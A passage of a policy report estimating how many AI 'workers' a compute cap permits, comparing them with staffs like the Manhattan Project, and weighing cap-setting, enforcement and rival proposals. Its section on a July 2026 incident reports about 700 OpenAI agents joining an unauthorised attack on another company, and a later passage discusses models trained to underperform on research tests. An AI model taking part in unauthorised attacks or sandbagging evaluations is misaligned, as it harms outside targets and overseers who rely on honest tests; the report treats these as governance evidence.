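The cap allows about 5 million task-equivalent workers at once, with a range of 0.6 to 36 million. If λ = 0.5, 5 million workers on one research problem would make progress about 2,200 times as fast as a single worker. That multiple would be 480 at λ = 0.4 and 106,000 at λ = 0.75.

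The raw count is the right one for separate jobs, such as answering customers or translating documents, where λ is close to 1, while the discounted count is for work on a shared problem. At λ = 0.5, the 60-fold range from 600,000 to 36 million workers shrinks to a range from about 770 to 6,000. A better estimate of λ would therefore improve the discounted count more than a better estimate of the FLOP per token.

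The estimator also has to apply the discount before converting to full-time employees. A copy that works all week does 4.2 times as much as an employee, and this factor shouldn't be discounted because the copy does the work in sequence and doesn't have to coordinate with itself. At λ = 0.5, the 5 million workers do 4.2 × √5,000,000, or about 9,400, times as much as one employee. Multiplying by 4.2 before taking the square root gives about 4,600, which is too low.

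Finally, the estimate should state how many projects the workers share. If a company split 5 million workers evenly among 1,000 unrelated projects, each project would have 5,000 workers and advance about 71 times as fast as with one worker, again at λ = 0.5. These speedups would total about 71,000, over 30 times the speedup from putting all 5 million workers on one project. A regulator worried about one decisive breakthrough should use the single-project figure, while one worried about a company's reach across the whole economy should use the total or the raw number of workers.

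## Comparing the count with human organisations

A cap of 10^20 FLOP/s of delivered compute allows about 5 million task-equivalent workers, which together do as much work as 21 million full-time employees. That is about 170 times the staff of the Manhattan Project at its peak and ten times the staff of Walmart, the world's largest employer. Even if each AI worker needed 10^15 FLOP/s, the central estimate for a human brain, matching the output of the Manhattan Project's peak staff would use 30% of the cap.

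Headcount is a weak guide to danger, though. The comparison can show that a compute cap allows a workforce as large as a given project's, but not that a workforce of that size would be dangerous.

### Making the comparison

The method has five steps:

1. Choose an outcome the regulator wants to prevent, such as a secret weapons programme or a sudden advance in AI.
2. Find human groups that achieved something similar.
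3. Take each group's staff at its peak and, where possible, count the people who did the technical thinking separately.
4. Divide by 4.2 to get the number of AI workers that would match them by running all week.
5. Divide that by the number of workers the cap allows.

The Manhattan Project had 125,310 employees at its peak. Dividing by 4.2 gives about 29,800 AI workers, or 0.6% of the 5 million allowed under the cap.

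The third step is the easiest to get wrong because histories give several sizes for the same project. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) cites a once-secret personnel report that puts the project's peak workforce at 125,310 and its total hires by the end of 1946 at about 610,000. Wellerstein estimates that around 485,000 people had worked on the bomb by August 1945. The totals are much higher than the peak because turnover was high. Construction at Hanford, the plutonium site, lost an average of 20% of its workers every month. A cap limits how many AI workers can run at one moment, so it should be compared with the peak. Using the wartime total would overstate the project's size by a factor of about four.

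Using a town's population causes a similar error. The National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* puts the population of Los Alamos, where the scientists designed the bomb, at 6,000 by 1945, but that includes families. Wellerstein's graph of contractors' employees shows "a couple thousand people at most" for Los Alamos and its related sites. The graph leaves out soldiers, some of whom did technical work there, so the technical staff may have been somewhat larger.

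Figures for the other government projects are rougher. NASA estimates that 400,000 people worked on the Apollo moon programme at its height, mostly for contractors. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the United States, keeps its size secret, and outside estimates usually fall between 30,000 and 40,000. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, the main civilian body in the Soviet biological weapons programme, estimated that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people.

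The table uses three conversions. The low one assumes the least compute per worker, so the cap allows 36 million workers. The middle one allows 5 million, and the high one, based on the brain figure, allows 100,000.

| Group | Staff | Share of cap, low | Share of cap, middle | Share of cap, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart | 2.1 million | 1.4% | 10% | 500% |
| Apollo, at its height | 400,000 | 0.3% | 1.9% | 95% |
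| Manhattan Project, June 1944 | 125,310 | 0.08% | 0.6% | 30% |
| Soviet biological weapons programme | 60,000 | 0.04% | 0.3% | 14% |
| NSA | 35,000 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 8% |
| Frontier AI companies, autumn 2025 | 10,000 | 0.007% | 0.05% | 2.4% |
| Los Alamos, contractors' staff | 2,000 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| OpenAI, February 2023 | 375 | 0.0002% | 0.002% | 0.09% |

If the cap counts peak compute, every share is 3 to 20 times higher. Under the high conversion, the Manhattan Project's staff would then need one to six times the cap, while Los Alamos would still need less than a tenth of it. The choice of conversion and the wording of the law therefore matter for the largest projects but make little difference for a group of a few thousand people.

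### Research staff at AI companies

The work of AI companies is the closest match to what an AI workforce could do, since their researchers work almost entirely on computers. The comparison is also directly relevant to the concern that AI could speed up its own development. Epoch AI estimated that the frontier companies employ around 10,000 people in total and noted that fewer of them are researchers.

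Epoch AI's total for the whole industry is now out of date. The Financial Times, citing two unnamed people, reported that OpenAI had 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, according to its stock market filing, cited in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. These two companies now employ about as many people as Epoch AI counted in total. But matching even 30,000 employees would use only 0.14% of the cap on the middle conversion, or 7% on the high one.

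Current staff numbers are also harder to interpret than older ones, because staff now use AI for much of their work. The average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Code is a poor measure of research, but a company with 5,300 such employees clearly produces more than its headcount suggests. A staff count from before these tools is a better measure of the human labour that a breakthrough takes. The Information reported that OpenAI had 375 employees in February of the year it grew to 770. That year was almost certainly 2023, which would date the count to the month before OpenAI released GPT-4.

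### Small groups

Some of the most important advances in AI came from even smaller groups. In 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto built AlexNet, the image-recognition program that led much of the field to adopt neural networks. Five years later, eight authors published the transformer, the design used in almost all of today's language models. Both groups built on many other people's work and used equipment that others had developed, but the cap could hardly have held them back by restricting their numbers, since eight people would use 0.002% of it on the high conversion.

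Small groups have also done serious harm. A handful of chemists in the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made the nerve agent sarin that cult members released on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The attack killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an April 2026 experiment in which nine AI agents outperformed two human researchers on an AI safety problem. The agents, which shared their findings in a forum, closed 97% of a performance gap, while the researchers closed 23% in a week. The agents used around $18,000 of compute and worked 800 hours in total, about ten times as many as the two researchers would have worked in a normal week. Anthropic ran the test itself, and the problem had a measurable score that the agents could try to raise, which many research problems lack.

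The cost gives a rough upper limit on the hardware used. At $18,000 for 800 hours, each agent cost $22.50 an hour, enough to rent seven or eight H100s at $3 an hour. Nine agents would then have used about 68 H100s, less than 0.1% of the 100,000 or so that a cap on peak compute allows. The real share was probably much lower, because the bill may include the agents' experiments.

### Manual work

Most of the Manhattan Project's staff built and then operated the factories at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which an AI model can't do. Los Alamos accounted for under 2% of the peak workforce. A fair comparison for AI labour is therefore the technical staff plus the people who did the rest of the project's office work. There was a lot of office work too. Wellerstein mentions that by 1942 the FBI was receiving 110,000 requests a month to check people's names against its files, though not all of them were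 for the bomb.

Leaving out the manual workers makes the AI workforce needed to match the project's thinking much smaller, so the cap looks looser. But that workforce alone couldn't have produced a bomb, because about 100,000 people would still have had to pour concrete and run machines. Robots may eventually do such work, and the count would then have to include the compute that controls them.

AI agents currently do a narrow range of work, even within offices, so an AI workforce is much closer to a software company than to the Manhattan Project. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an Anthropic study in which software engineering made up close to half of the actions agents took with outside tools. Customer service, sales and finance had much smaller shares.

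### Materials, money and secrecy

Projects with large staffs often had other things they needed too, so we can't tell from a headcount how much the staff contributed. The scientists at Los Alamos could not have built a weapon without the uranium and plutonium that the project's factories produced. Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and its own laboratories, but its attempts to use biological weapons killed nobody. More researchers might have helped, but a group that lacks the right material can't replace it with labour alone.

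Money is less of an obstacle for the companies that a cap would affect. The Manhattan Project cost $2 billion at the time, which Wellerstein converts to about $30 billion in 2012 dollars, or over $40 billion today. OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 alone is larger. Money would still seriously limit criminals who steal a model and run it on a few rented servers.

Headcount may understate the danger of AI workers because a project that uses them is easier to keep secret. Around one American in 250 worked on the atomic bomb during the Second World War, and the army had to recruit, house and screen them. Any of them might have talked, and some of the scientists at Los Alamos did pass secrets to the Soviet Union. AI workers need no houses or salaries, and a company could add a hundred thousand of them to a project while telling only a few people what it was for. The company would also avoid the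 kind of turnover seen at Hanford, where managers had to replace a fifth of the construction workers every month.

Human staff can also refuse to do harmful work. A government that wants thousands of people to build an illegal weapon has to persuade or coerce them, and some will resign or tell a journalist. Developers train AI models to refuse such work too, but someone who controls a model's weights may be able to remove that training from every copy at once. An AI group could therefore be more dangerous than a human group of the same size, even if it were no more productive.

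### Experts and average workers

Los Alamos had several of the world's best physicists, and a larger number of average physicists would not have replaced them. The count of task-equivalent workers covers only tasks the model can do, so it doesn't indicate whether the model can solve the hardest problem in a project.

Tests on real office work suggest that the best models still fall short of an ordinary employee. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave tasks from its own work to six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

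The advantage could reverse quickly. A human organisation can't hire a thousand people as good as its best scientist, because they don't exist. But if a model reaches that level, its operator can run as many copies as the hardware allows. A cap that permits millions of mediocre workers this year may permit the same number of experts after the next model's release.

### What the comparison can support

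The successful organisations ranged from three people to 400,000, and many other groups of the same sizes never did anything remarkable. Walmart employs more than 15 times as many people as the Manhattan Project did at its peak, but it isn't considered a nuclear threat. The method therefore can't identify a number of workers at which danger begins.

The comparison can still rule out the claim that a cap would stop a project by leaving it with too few workers. A cap of 10^20 FLOP/s of delivered compute would allow enough workers for a group the size of Los Alamos on every conversion in the table. Even at 10^17 FLOP/s per brain, the top of Carlsmith's range, matching 2,000 employees would take a little under half of the cap. If the cap makes such a project harder, it must do so in some other way, for example by slowing each copy or by preventing the use of models that need more compute to solve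 a problem at all.

An AI workforce that matches a historical project could finish the same amount of work much sooner. Los Alamos operated for a little over two years during the war, so 2,000 people did at most about 5,000 person-years of work. On the middle conversion, a system at the cap does that much in about two hours. The project itself would take much longer, because some steps must be done in order and experiments take time, but an estimator who compares only headcounts will miss how much work the remaining capacity could do.

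The comparison is most informative for projects that need little besides computer work. Software, mathematics and AI research come closest to this, though OpenAI names compute for experiments as one of the limits on its own research. The comparison is least informative for weapons that depend on controlled materials or large factories. An estimate for such a weapon should list the non-labour requirements, and who could supply them, next to the headcount.

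### Anthropic's 30,000 agents

Large groups of AI agents already exist. In August 2026 about 30,000 were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic's monitoring system analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month. If nearly all of those came from this platform, the figures are enough for a rough estimate of the compute:

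1. A billion decisions divided among 30,000 agents comes to one every 80 seconds for each agent.
2. SemiAnalysis found a median input of 140,000 tokens in coding sessions. At 300 input tokens per output token, each decision involves writing about 470 tokens.
3. The model also has to process new input. With an ideal cache, that is about 1,100 tokens per decision. If 9% of the input is new, as in SemiAnalysis's own use of agents, it is about 12,600.
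4. Each agent therefore processes 20 to 160 tokens per second.
5. At 245 billion FLOP per token, 30,000 agents need between 1.4 × 10^17 and 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

That is 0.14% to 1.2% of a cap on delivered compute. It would take 600 to 5,000 H100-equivalents at the rate OpenAI's hardware delivered in autumn 2025. Anthropic had 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of that year. The true figure could be several times higher, because Anthropic's internal models may use more compute per token, the attention mechanism requires extra computation, and one decision may take more than one call to the model.

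Thirty thousand agents running all week would match 126,000 employees if each agent worked at a person's pace, which is almost exactly the Manhattan Project's peak workforce. Adding 126,000 researchers to Anthropic's staff of 5,300 should have sped up progress about fivefold, even at λ = 0.5. After an 11-week investigation, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This suggests that the agents did much less than 126,000 employees would have.

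The comparison isn't exact, since fewer agents were probably running early in that period and experiments need compute as well as labour. Outsiders also can't easily check the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative. Even so, the gap is a good reason not to treat a count of agents as a count of employees. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic reported that Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the research it measured.

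OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. On the same basis, Anthropic's 30,000 agents come to about 17 agent days for each of its employees, including those outside research. The companies may be counting different things. For example, one might count an agent as running while it waits for a test to finish, and the other might not. OpenAI also found that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully.

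A regulator would learn more from how much work agents finish than from how many are running. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its compute. A regulator could check those compute figures directly against a cap, without converting agents into people.

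### The July 2026 attack

According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents formed a group during a security test, and about 700 of them joined an unauthorised attack on another company in July 2026.

If those agents used compute at the same rate as Anthropic's, the 700 needed between 3 × 10^15 and 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s, or 0.003% to 0.03% of the cap, and all 1,200 needed at most 0.05%. An agent working on a hard security test may use far more tokens than one doing routine engineering, but even at ten times the rate, the 700 would have needed at most 0.3%.

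At OpenAI's autumn 2025 rate, the 700 agents come to about 13 H100-equivalents on the lower estimate and about 110 on the higher, which would fit in 2 to 14 ordinary eight-chip servers. On its own, such a group would be far below the 10^18 FLOP/s at which Aguirre would require companies to report their models. A system at the full cap could run between 3,500 and 30,000 such groups at once.

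## Setting a cap when estimates differ by orders of magnitude

To choose a cap, a regulator has to decide how many AI workers to allow and how much risk of exceeding that number to accept. For a limit of 10,000 workers, Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's digital workforce gives a cap of about 1.7 × 10^17 FLOP/s of delivered compute if the regulator accepts an even chance of exceeding the limit. If the regulator accepts only a 5% chance, the cap falls to about 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which is what two H100s would deliver at their full 8-bit speed.

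### The procedure

1. Fix the largest acceptable group.
2. Estimate the FLOP/s that one worker needs, as a range of values with probabilities attached. The range should be on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the number by ten.
3. Choose the acceptable chance of exceeding the limit.
4. Find the FLOP/s per worker that the true figure has only that chance of falling below, and multiply it by the size of the group.

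The fourth step uses a low estimate of the compute each worker needs, because the danger is that workers need less than expected and more of them fit under the cap.

For the first step, a limit of 10,000 workers is a natural choice for a regulator worried that AI could speed up its own development. *Counting AGIs*, a forum post, estimates that thousands to tens of thousands of researchers have driven recent AI progress. A limit of 1 million would suit a regulator worried about a company's reach across the economy.

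For the second step, Epoch AI's median of 7 million workers on 1.16 × 10^20 FLOP/s works out to 1.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s per worker, with a 90% interval from 3.9 × 10^11 to 2.9 × 10^14. The interval extends further below the median than above it, so the next table fits a separate bell curve to each side. On the lower side, which is the one that matters here, one standard deviation is almost exactly a factor of ten. The H100-equivalents assume that hardware delivers compute at the rate OpenAI's did in autumn 2025.

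| Accepted chance of exceeding the limit | Cap for 10,000 workers, FLOP/s | H100-equivalents | Cap for 1 million workers, FLOP/s | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 × 10^17 | 690 | 1.7 × 10^19 | 69,000 |
| 20% | 2.4 × 10^16 | 100 | 2.4 × 10^18 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 8.8 × 10^15 | 37 | 8.8 × 10^17 | 3,700 |
| 5% | 3.9 × 10^15 | 16 | 3.9 × 10^17 | 1,600 |
| 1% | 8 × 10^14 | 3 | 8 × 10^16 | 340 |

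Epoch AI assumes each worker works eight hours a day. If the limit is meant to apply to workers running at the same time, every cap in the table triples.

Lowering the accepted chance of exceeding the worker limit from 50% to 5% divides the compute cap by 43, while lowering the limit itself from 1 million workers to 10,000 divides the cap by 100. The choice of method can matter just as much. A regulator who used the central estimate of the brain's compute, 10^15 FLOP/s per worker, would set the cap for 10,000 workers at 10^19 FLOP/s. Under Epoch AI's distribution, that cap has a 99% chance of allowing more than 10,000 workers.

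### Which input matters most

Epoch AI gives ranges for four inputs. If they are independent, their variances on a logarithmic scale add up, so the widest range dominates.

| Input | Range | Highest ÷ lowest | Share of variance, hardware known | Share of variance, delivered compute known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's chips, H100-equivalents | 0.8 to 1.4 million | 1.75 | 2% | — |
| Utilisation | 5% to 30% | 6 | 17% | — |
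| FLOP per token | 100 to 600 billion | 6 | 17% | 21% |
| Tokens per working day | 240,000 to 8 million | 33 | 65% | 79% |

Most of the uncertainty under either kind of cap comes from how many tokens a day's work takes. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a forum post that predicts electricity use from similar scenarios, also singles out tokens per unit of useful work as poorly measured.

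A cap on delivered compute eliminates the first two rows, because the law sets that quantity directly. (A cap on peak compute eliminates only the first.) Epoch AI's interval includes both rows, so it is wider than a regulator with a delivered-compute cap needs. The four published ranges combined span a factor of about 80, but Epoch AI's interval spans a factor of 750, presumably because its calculation allows for more extreme values and mixes different ways of counting tokens and workers.

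If we use only the last two rows, the cap for 10,000 workers is 3.9 × 10^16 FLOP/s at a 50% chance and 5.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s at a 5% chance. The 50% cap is a quarter of the one from Epoch AI's full distribution, while the 5% cap is 40% higher than its equivalent there. The 5% cap is therefore less sensitive to the choice of distribution, though both distributions rest on the same evidence about tokens.

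### Why ordinary averages mislead

If a regulator averages conflicting estimates, the highest one can dominate the result. At a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s, the eight published estimates converted earlier range from 100,000 to 107 million human-speed copies. Their ordinary average is about 16 million, which is higher than seven of the eight, because Aschenbrenner's assumptions alone contribute 85% of it.

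If the regulator instead averages the eight estimates of FLOP/s per copy and then divides the cap by that average, the answer changes. The average is 2.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so the cap allows about 450,000 copies. This time the largest estimate of compute per copy, from Davidson's projected GPT-6, dominates the average. The two answers differ by a factor of 35 only because the regulator divided before averaging in one case and after averaging in the other.

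Averaging the logarithms avoids this. It gives about 1.9 million copies either way, close to the middle of the list.

The one proper use of an ordinary average is to estimate expected harm if harm is proportional to the number of AI workers, because the average includes the small chance of a huge workforce. On the curve fitted above, the average for a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s is about 80 million workers, 14 times the median. But most of that average comes from the top few per cent of the distribution, the part Epoch AI knows least about.

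### What each kind of error costs

A cap that is too high permits a workforce as large as the one it was meant to prevent, and possibly much larger. For a cap based on the middle estimate for 10,000 workers, Epoch AI's distribution implies a 5% chance that it allows more than 430,000. This might go unnoticed, because every company could be complying with the law.

A cap that is too low stops ordinary services. OpenAI used about 10^20 FLOP/s to serve hundreds of millions of people in autumn 2025, when ChatGPT was sending roughly 4 billion messages a day. With the same mix of work, a system could send about 6 million messages a day at the middle cap for 10,000 workers and about 130,000 at the strict cap.

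Such a cap would also affect many organisations that don't build leading models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A limit of 16 H100-equivalents per cluster, the strict cap for 10,000 workers, would restrict anyone with more than two ordinary eight-chip servers.

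The extent of this damage depends on what counts as one system. Under a strict reading of Aguirre's definition, each customer's conversation is a separate system. At 61 tokens per second and 245 billion FLOP per token, a conversation uses about 1.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s, far below even the strict cap. A chatbot could then operate normally, while a large team of agents working together would exceed the cap. But the regulator would have to check that thousands of supposedly separate agents weren't sharing results, which is much harder than counting the chips in a building.

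### Weighing the two errors

Suppose that each factor of ten by which the cap is too high does a fixed amount of harm, and each factor of ten by which it is too low does a different fixed amount. The cap with the lowest expected cost is the one where:

chance of exceeding the limit = harm if too low ÷ (harm if too low + harm if too high)

If both errors are equally bad, the regulator should choose the middle cap. Accepting a 5% chance that the cap is too high is right if setting it ten times too high is 19 times as bad as setting it ten times too low. Accepting a 1% chance is right if it is 99 times as bad. A regulator who asks for "95% confidence" because it is customary in statistics has therefore made a judgement about harm, perhaps without realising it.

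The main argument for a high ratio is that a cap that is too strict is easier to correct than one that is too loose. A government can raise a strict cap, but *Keep the Future Human* argues that a powerful system is very hard to withdraw once it is deployed, and that a developer who has spent heavily on one will be under great pressure to use it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) apply the same reasoning to training compute. They choose conservative limits because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and they consider the harm from a limit that is too high to be massive.

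There is also a good case against a low cap, because its harm is nearly certain, while the harm from exceeding 10,000 workers is speculative. No known group size marks the point where danger begins, and the workers in Epoch AI's estimate can do only the tasks that current models can do. The world's working population is also hundreds of times larger than even 7 million of them. Setting the cap too low isn't fully reversible either, because relaxing it later doesn't make up for the several years people may have spent without useful services.

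Precaution also makes the cap depend most on the weakest evidence. The strict cap is based on the upper end of Epoch AI's interval, about 300 million workers, and lowering the accepted risk from 5% to 1% divides the cap by almost another five. Someone who worries about ever less likely cases can justify almost any cap, down to a single chip.

Enforcing a cap restricts freedom as well as costing money. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would mean giving up beneficial uses of AI, risking leaks of sensitive information and creating some openings for authoritarian abuse, though they think an uncontrolled race carries a greater risk of such abuse. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) defends another plan to regulate chips. It notes that bans can justify a general growth in government power, as happened with drug laws. It also guesses that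 the plan would raise chip prices by a few per cent, which is small compared with the 30% annual fall in the price of a given amount of computing. That guess wouldn't apply to a cap so low that companies had to break up or shut down most of their clusters.

### Caps too low to enforce

A strict cap may protect less than a looser one because inspectors can't find the small clusters that break it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examined how well governments could detect hidden data centres of different sizes. A site with more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents draws around 10 MW and needs large cooling equipment that stands out on satellite images. In one test, a program that classifies such images found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones.

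The cooling equipment for a cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and a cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. Power records don't help much in finding a cluster that small, since millions of ordinary commercial customers use as much electricity. If the owner hides the site, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out undetected clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

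A cap set at 10,000 H100-equivalents, roughly the smallest size that satellites can reliably detect, has a 20% chance of allowing more than 1 million workers and a 94% chance of allowing more than 10,000. Satellite inspection could therefore support a limit of a million workers fairly well, but a limit of 10,000 would require tracking chips from the factory onwards. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible for new chips, because so few companies make them, but it doesn't cover chips already sold. They estimate that about a million of those may have no traceable owner. At Epoch AI's median of about 15 workers per H100-equivalent, a million H100-equivalents could run about 15 million workers.

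### Using more than one threshold

A regulator can attach different rules to different caps. Reporting is a small burden for a company, so the reporting threshold can be low, while a ban can start much higher. For a limit of 1 million workers, companies might have to report any system above 3.9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, where the chance of exceeding the limit is 5%. The ban could start at 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP/s, where the chance is 50%. Aguirre's proposal also has two tiers, but they are higher and further apart, at 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP/s.

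Between the two thresholds, the regulator could look at what a system does. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale et al., 2025) recommends using a training threshold this way, as a filter that triggers further scrutiny and has a procedure for updating it. Its reasons apply at least as well to inference, where the link between compute and danger is weaker. However, the regulator would need enough inspectors to act on the reports, and a tier gives no protection against a system that does its damage before anyone reviews it.

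### Lowering the cap as models improve

A fixed cap allows more workers every year as models need less compute for the same work. To keep the number of workers constant, the regulator has to divide the cap by the annual improvement:

cap after t years = starting cap ÷ (annual improvement)^t

Nobody has measured that improvement well for finished work. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of given ability falls by a factor of three each year. Milkweed expected inference costs to fall at least tenfold. Astral Codex Ten puts the fall in the price per token at 98% a year, or a factor of 50. Prices probably fall faster than the compute needed. The table starts from the middle cap for 1 million workers.

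| Annual improvement | Cap after one year, FLOP/s | Cap after two years, FLOP/s | H100-equivalents after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 5.5 × 10^18 | 1.8 × 10^18 | 7,600 |
| 10 times | 1.7 × 10^18 | 1.7 × 10^17 | 690 |
| 50 times | 3.3 × 10^17 | 6.6 × 10^15 | 27 |

Even at the slowest rate, the cap takes less than two years to drop below the size that satellites can reliably find. Revising the cap on a schedule keeps it accurate but makes it steadily harder to enforce, and companies would have to shrink their largest systems every year. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) warns that innovations in model design and training would soon make any fixed threshold outdated. Scher and colleagues conclude that governments would have to restrict some AI research too.

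Existing law offers no model for a cap that falls on schedule. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the European Union's AI Act allows updates to its training threshold of 10^25 FLOP but has no formula for making them automatically. The paper cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. Raising the threshold would keep the rule focused on the largest models as training runs grow, whereas a cap on the number of workers has to fall.

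A regulator could write the worker limit into law and let an agency recalculate the matching FLOP/s cap each year. Companies would still be uncertain about next year's cap, but legislators wouldn't have to vote on it every time a more efficient model appeared.

### Measuring tokens per task

Better measurement lets a regulator permit more compute without accepting more risk. The strict cap is low mainly because estimates of how many tokens a day's work takes are so uncertain. Suppose an agency ran each leading model on a standard set of timed tasks and could estimate the tokens in a working day to within a factor of two. If the middle estimate stayed the same, the 5% cap for 10,000 workers would rise from 5.5 × 10^15 to 1.3 × 10^16 FLOP/s. If companies also had to disclose the FLOP per token, the cap would rise to 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, nearly four times the original.

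The agency would have to choose the tasks carefully, because tokens per hour of human work vary widely between software and office jobs. A test of coding alone would give the wrong cap for a company that runs AI lawyers. The tests should also use the most efficient setup anyone has found for each model, because the law has to cover what a company could do if it tried.

Companies would have a reason to make their models look inefficient, since a model that seems to need more tokens per task gets a higher cap. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) discusses the similar problem of companies training models to underperform on tests of AI research. According to the paper, auditors could probably detect this by training the models further on the tested tasks and reviewing the company's research records. Deliberate padding may be harder to detect, because a model can have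 good reasons to write at length.

### Limiting tokens or agents

A limit on tokens would remove the uncertainty about compute per token. If each worker uses 240,000 to 8 million tokens per working day, 10,000 workers would use 2.4 to 80 billion tokens a day. But the number of tokens needed per task is more uncertain than the compute per token, and a token limit would not reduce that uncertainty. The limit would also encourage companies to use bigger models that accomplish more with each token, or to redefine their tokens so that each one holds more text.

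A limit on the number of agents is easier for the public to understand, but it fails unless it also limits their speed. AI 2027 forecasts agents that run at 50 times human speed. At that speed, a company with a legal limit of 10,000 agents could do as much work as 500,000 human-speed agents. Agents also differ in how busy they are, and an operator could merge several into one program to stay under the limit. The regulator would need a standard unit, such as an agent running at 10 tokens per second, which would in practice turn the rule into a token limit.

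Either limit requires someone to measure what happens inside the data centre. *Keep the Future Human* describes chips that permit a set amount of inference, counted in time, FLOP or possibly tokens, and then stop until a regulator renews the licence. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI systems while they run. Commercial providers already use the technology behind 15 of them, but Ansari rated none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the system itself. A limit on tokens or agents could therefore work for companies that cooperate with auditors, with a limit on chips as a backstop for those that don't.

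### Limits in other proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Only two set a speed in FLOP/s above which a system is illegal: Aguirre's essay and *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues. The next table uses Epoch AI's distribution to give the chance that a system at each threshold could run more than 10,000 or more than 1 million workers. The peak columns use H100-equivalents at 16-bit precision.

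| Threshold | More than 10,000, delivered | More than 10,000, peak | More than 1 million, delivered | More than 1 million, peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre, ban at 10^20 | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 85% | 59% |
| *A Narrow Path*, ban at 10^19 | 99% | 94% | 41% | 20% |
| Aguirre, reporting at 10^18 | 85% | 59% | 11% | 3% |
| *A Narrow Path*, licence at 10^17 | 41% | 20% | 1% | 0.2% |
| MIRI draft, monitoring at 16 H100-equivalents | — | 5% | — | under 0.1% |

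The threshold in the MIRI draft almost exactly matches the strict cap for 10,000 workers, but this is a coincidence, since Scher and colleagues chose it to make secret training difficult. Their draft prohibits clusters above 16 H100-equivalents (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored sites. Inside those sites, companies can keep running existing models on any number of chips, so the draft sets no upper limit on the number of AI workers. It is meant to keep them from ever becoming much more capable, by banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitoring those above 10^22.

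That approach avoids most of the uncertainty about tokens and workers, but it works only if governments act before a dangerous model exists. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once a model can cause a catastrophe just by running, inference needs controls too, and that these would be more invasive. Aguirre leaves open how to count operations at different bit widths. Scher and colleagues' treaty text defines an H100-equivalent by multiplying operations by their bit width, so switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic doesn't change whether a cluster is legal. The text also limits memory to 1,280 gigabytes, which would catch a cluster that has slow chips but enough memory to hold a very large model.

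The AI Futures Project's plan sets shares of a company's compute instead of an absolute number. An AI company would have to use at least 70% for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, which leaves at most 5% for making its models more capable. Auditors can check these percentages without knowing how much compute a worker needs. But a percentage doesn't limit the number of workers, which would grow with the company's fleet. Five per cent of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was about 87,000 H100-equivalents. At Epoch AI's median estimate, that is enough for roughly 1.3 million workers if none of it went to training or experiments.

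To deal with uncertainty, the plan suggests starting with a safety share of about 5%, low enough that little would be lost if companies spent all of it on making models more capable. The government would raise the share once it had seen the results, and would adjust both minimums as it measured the models' abilities. The AI Futures Project also offers alternatives, including a rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old for AI research. In the long term, it prefers a ceiling on risk, judged by independent assessors, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. It recognises that this is enormously high by aviation standards and may still be very hard to meet. Risk assessments would measure danger more directly than FLOP/s do, but they depend more on the assessors' judgement and are easier for a government to abuse.

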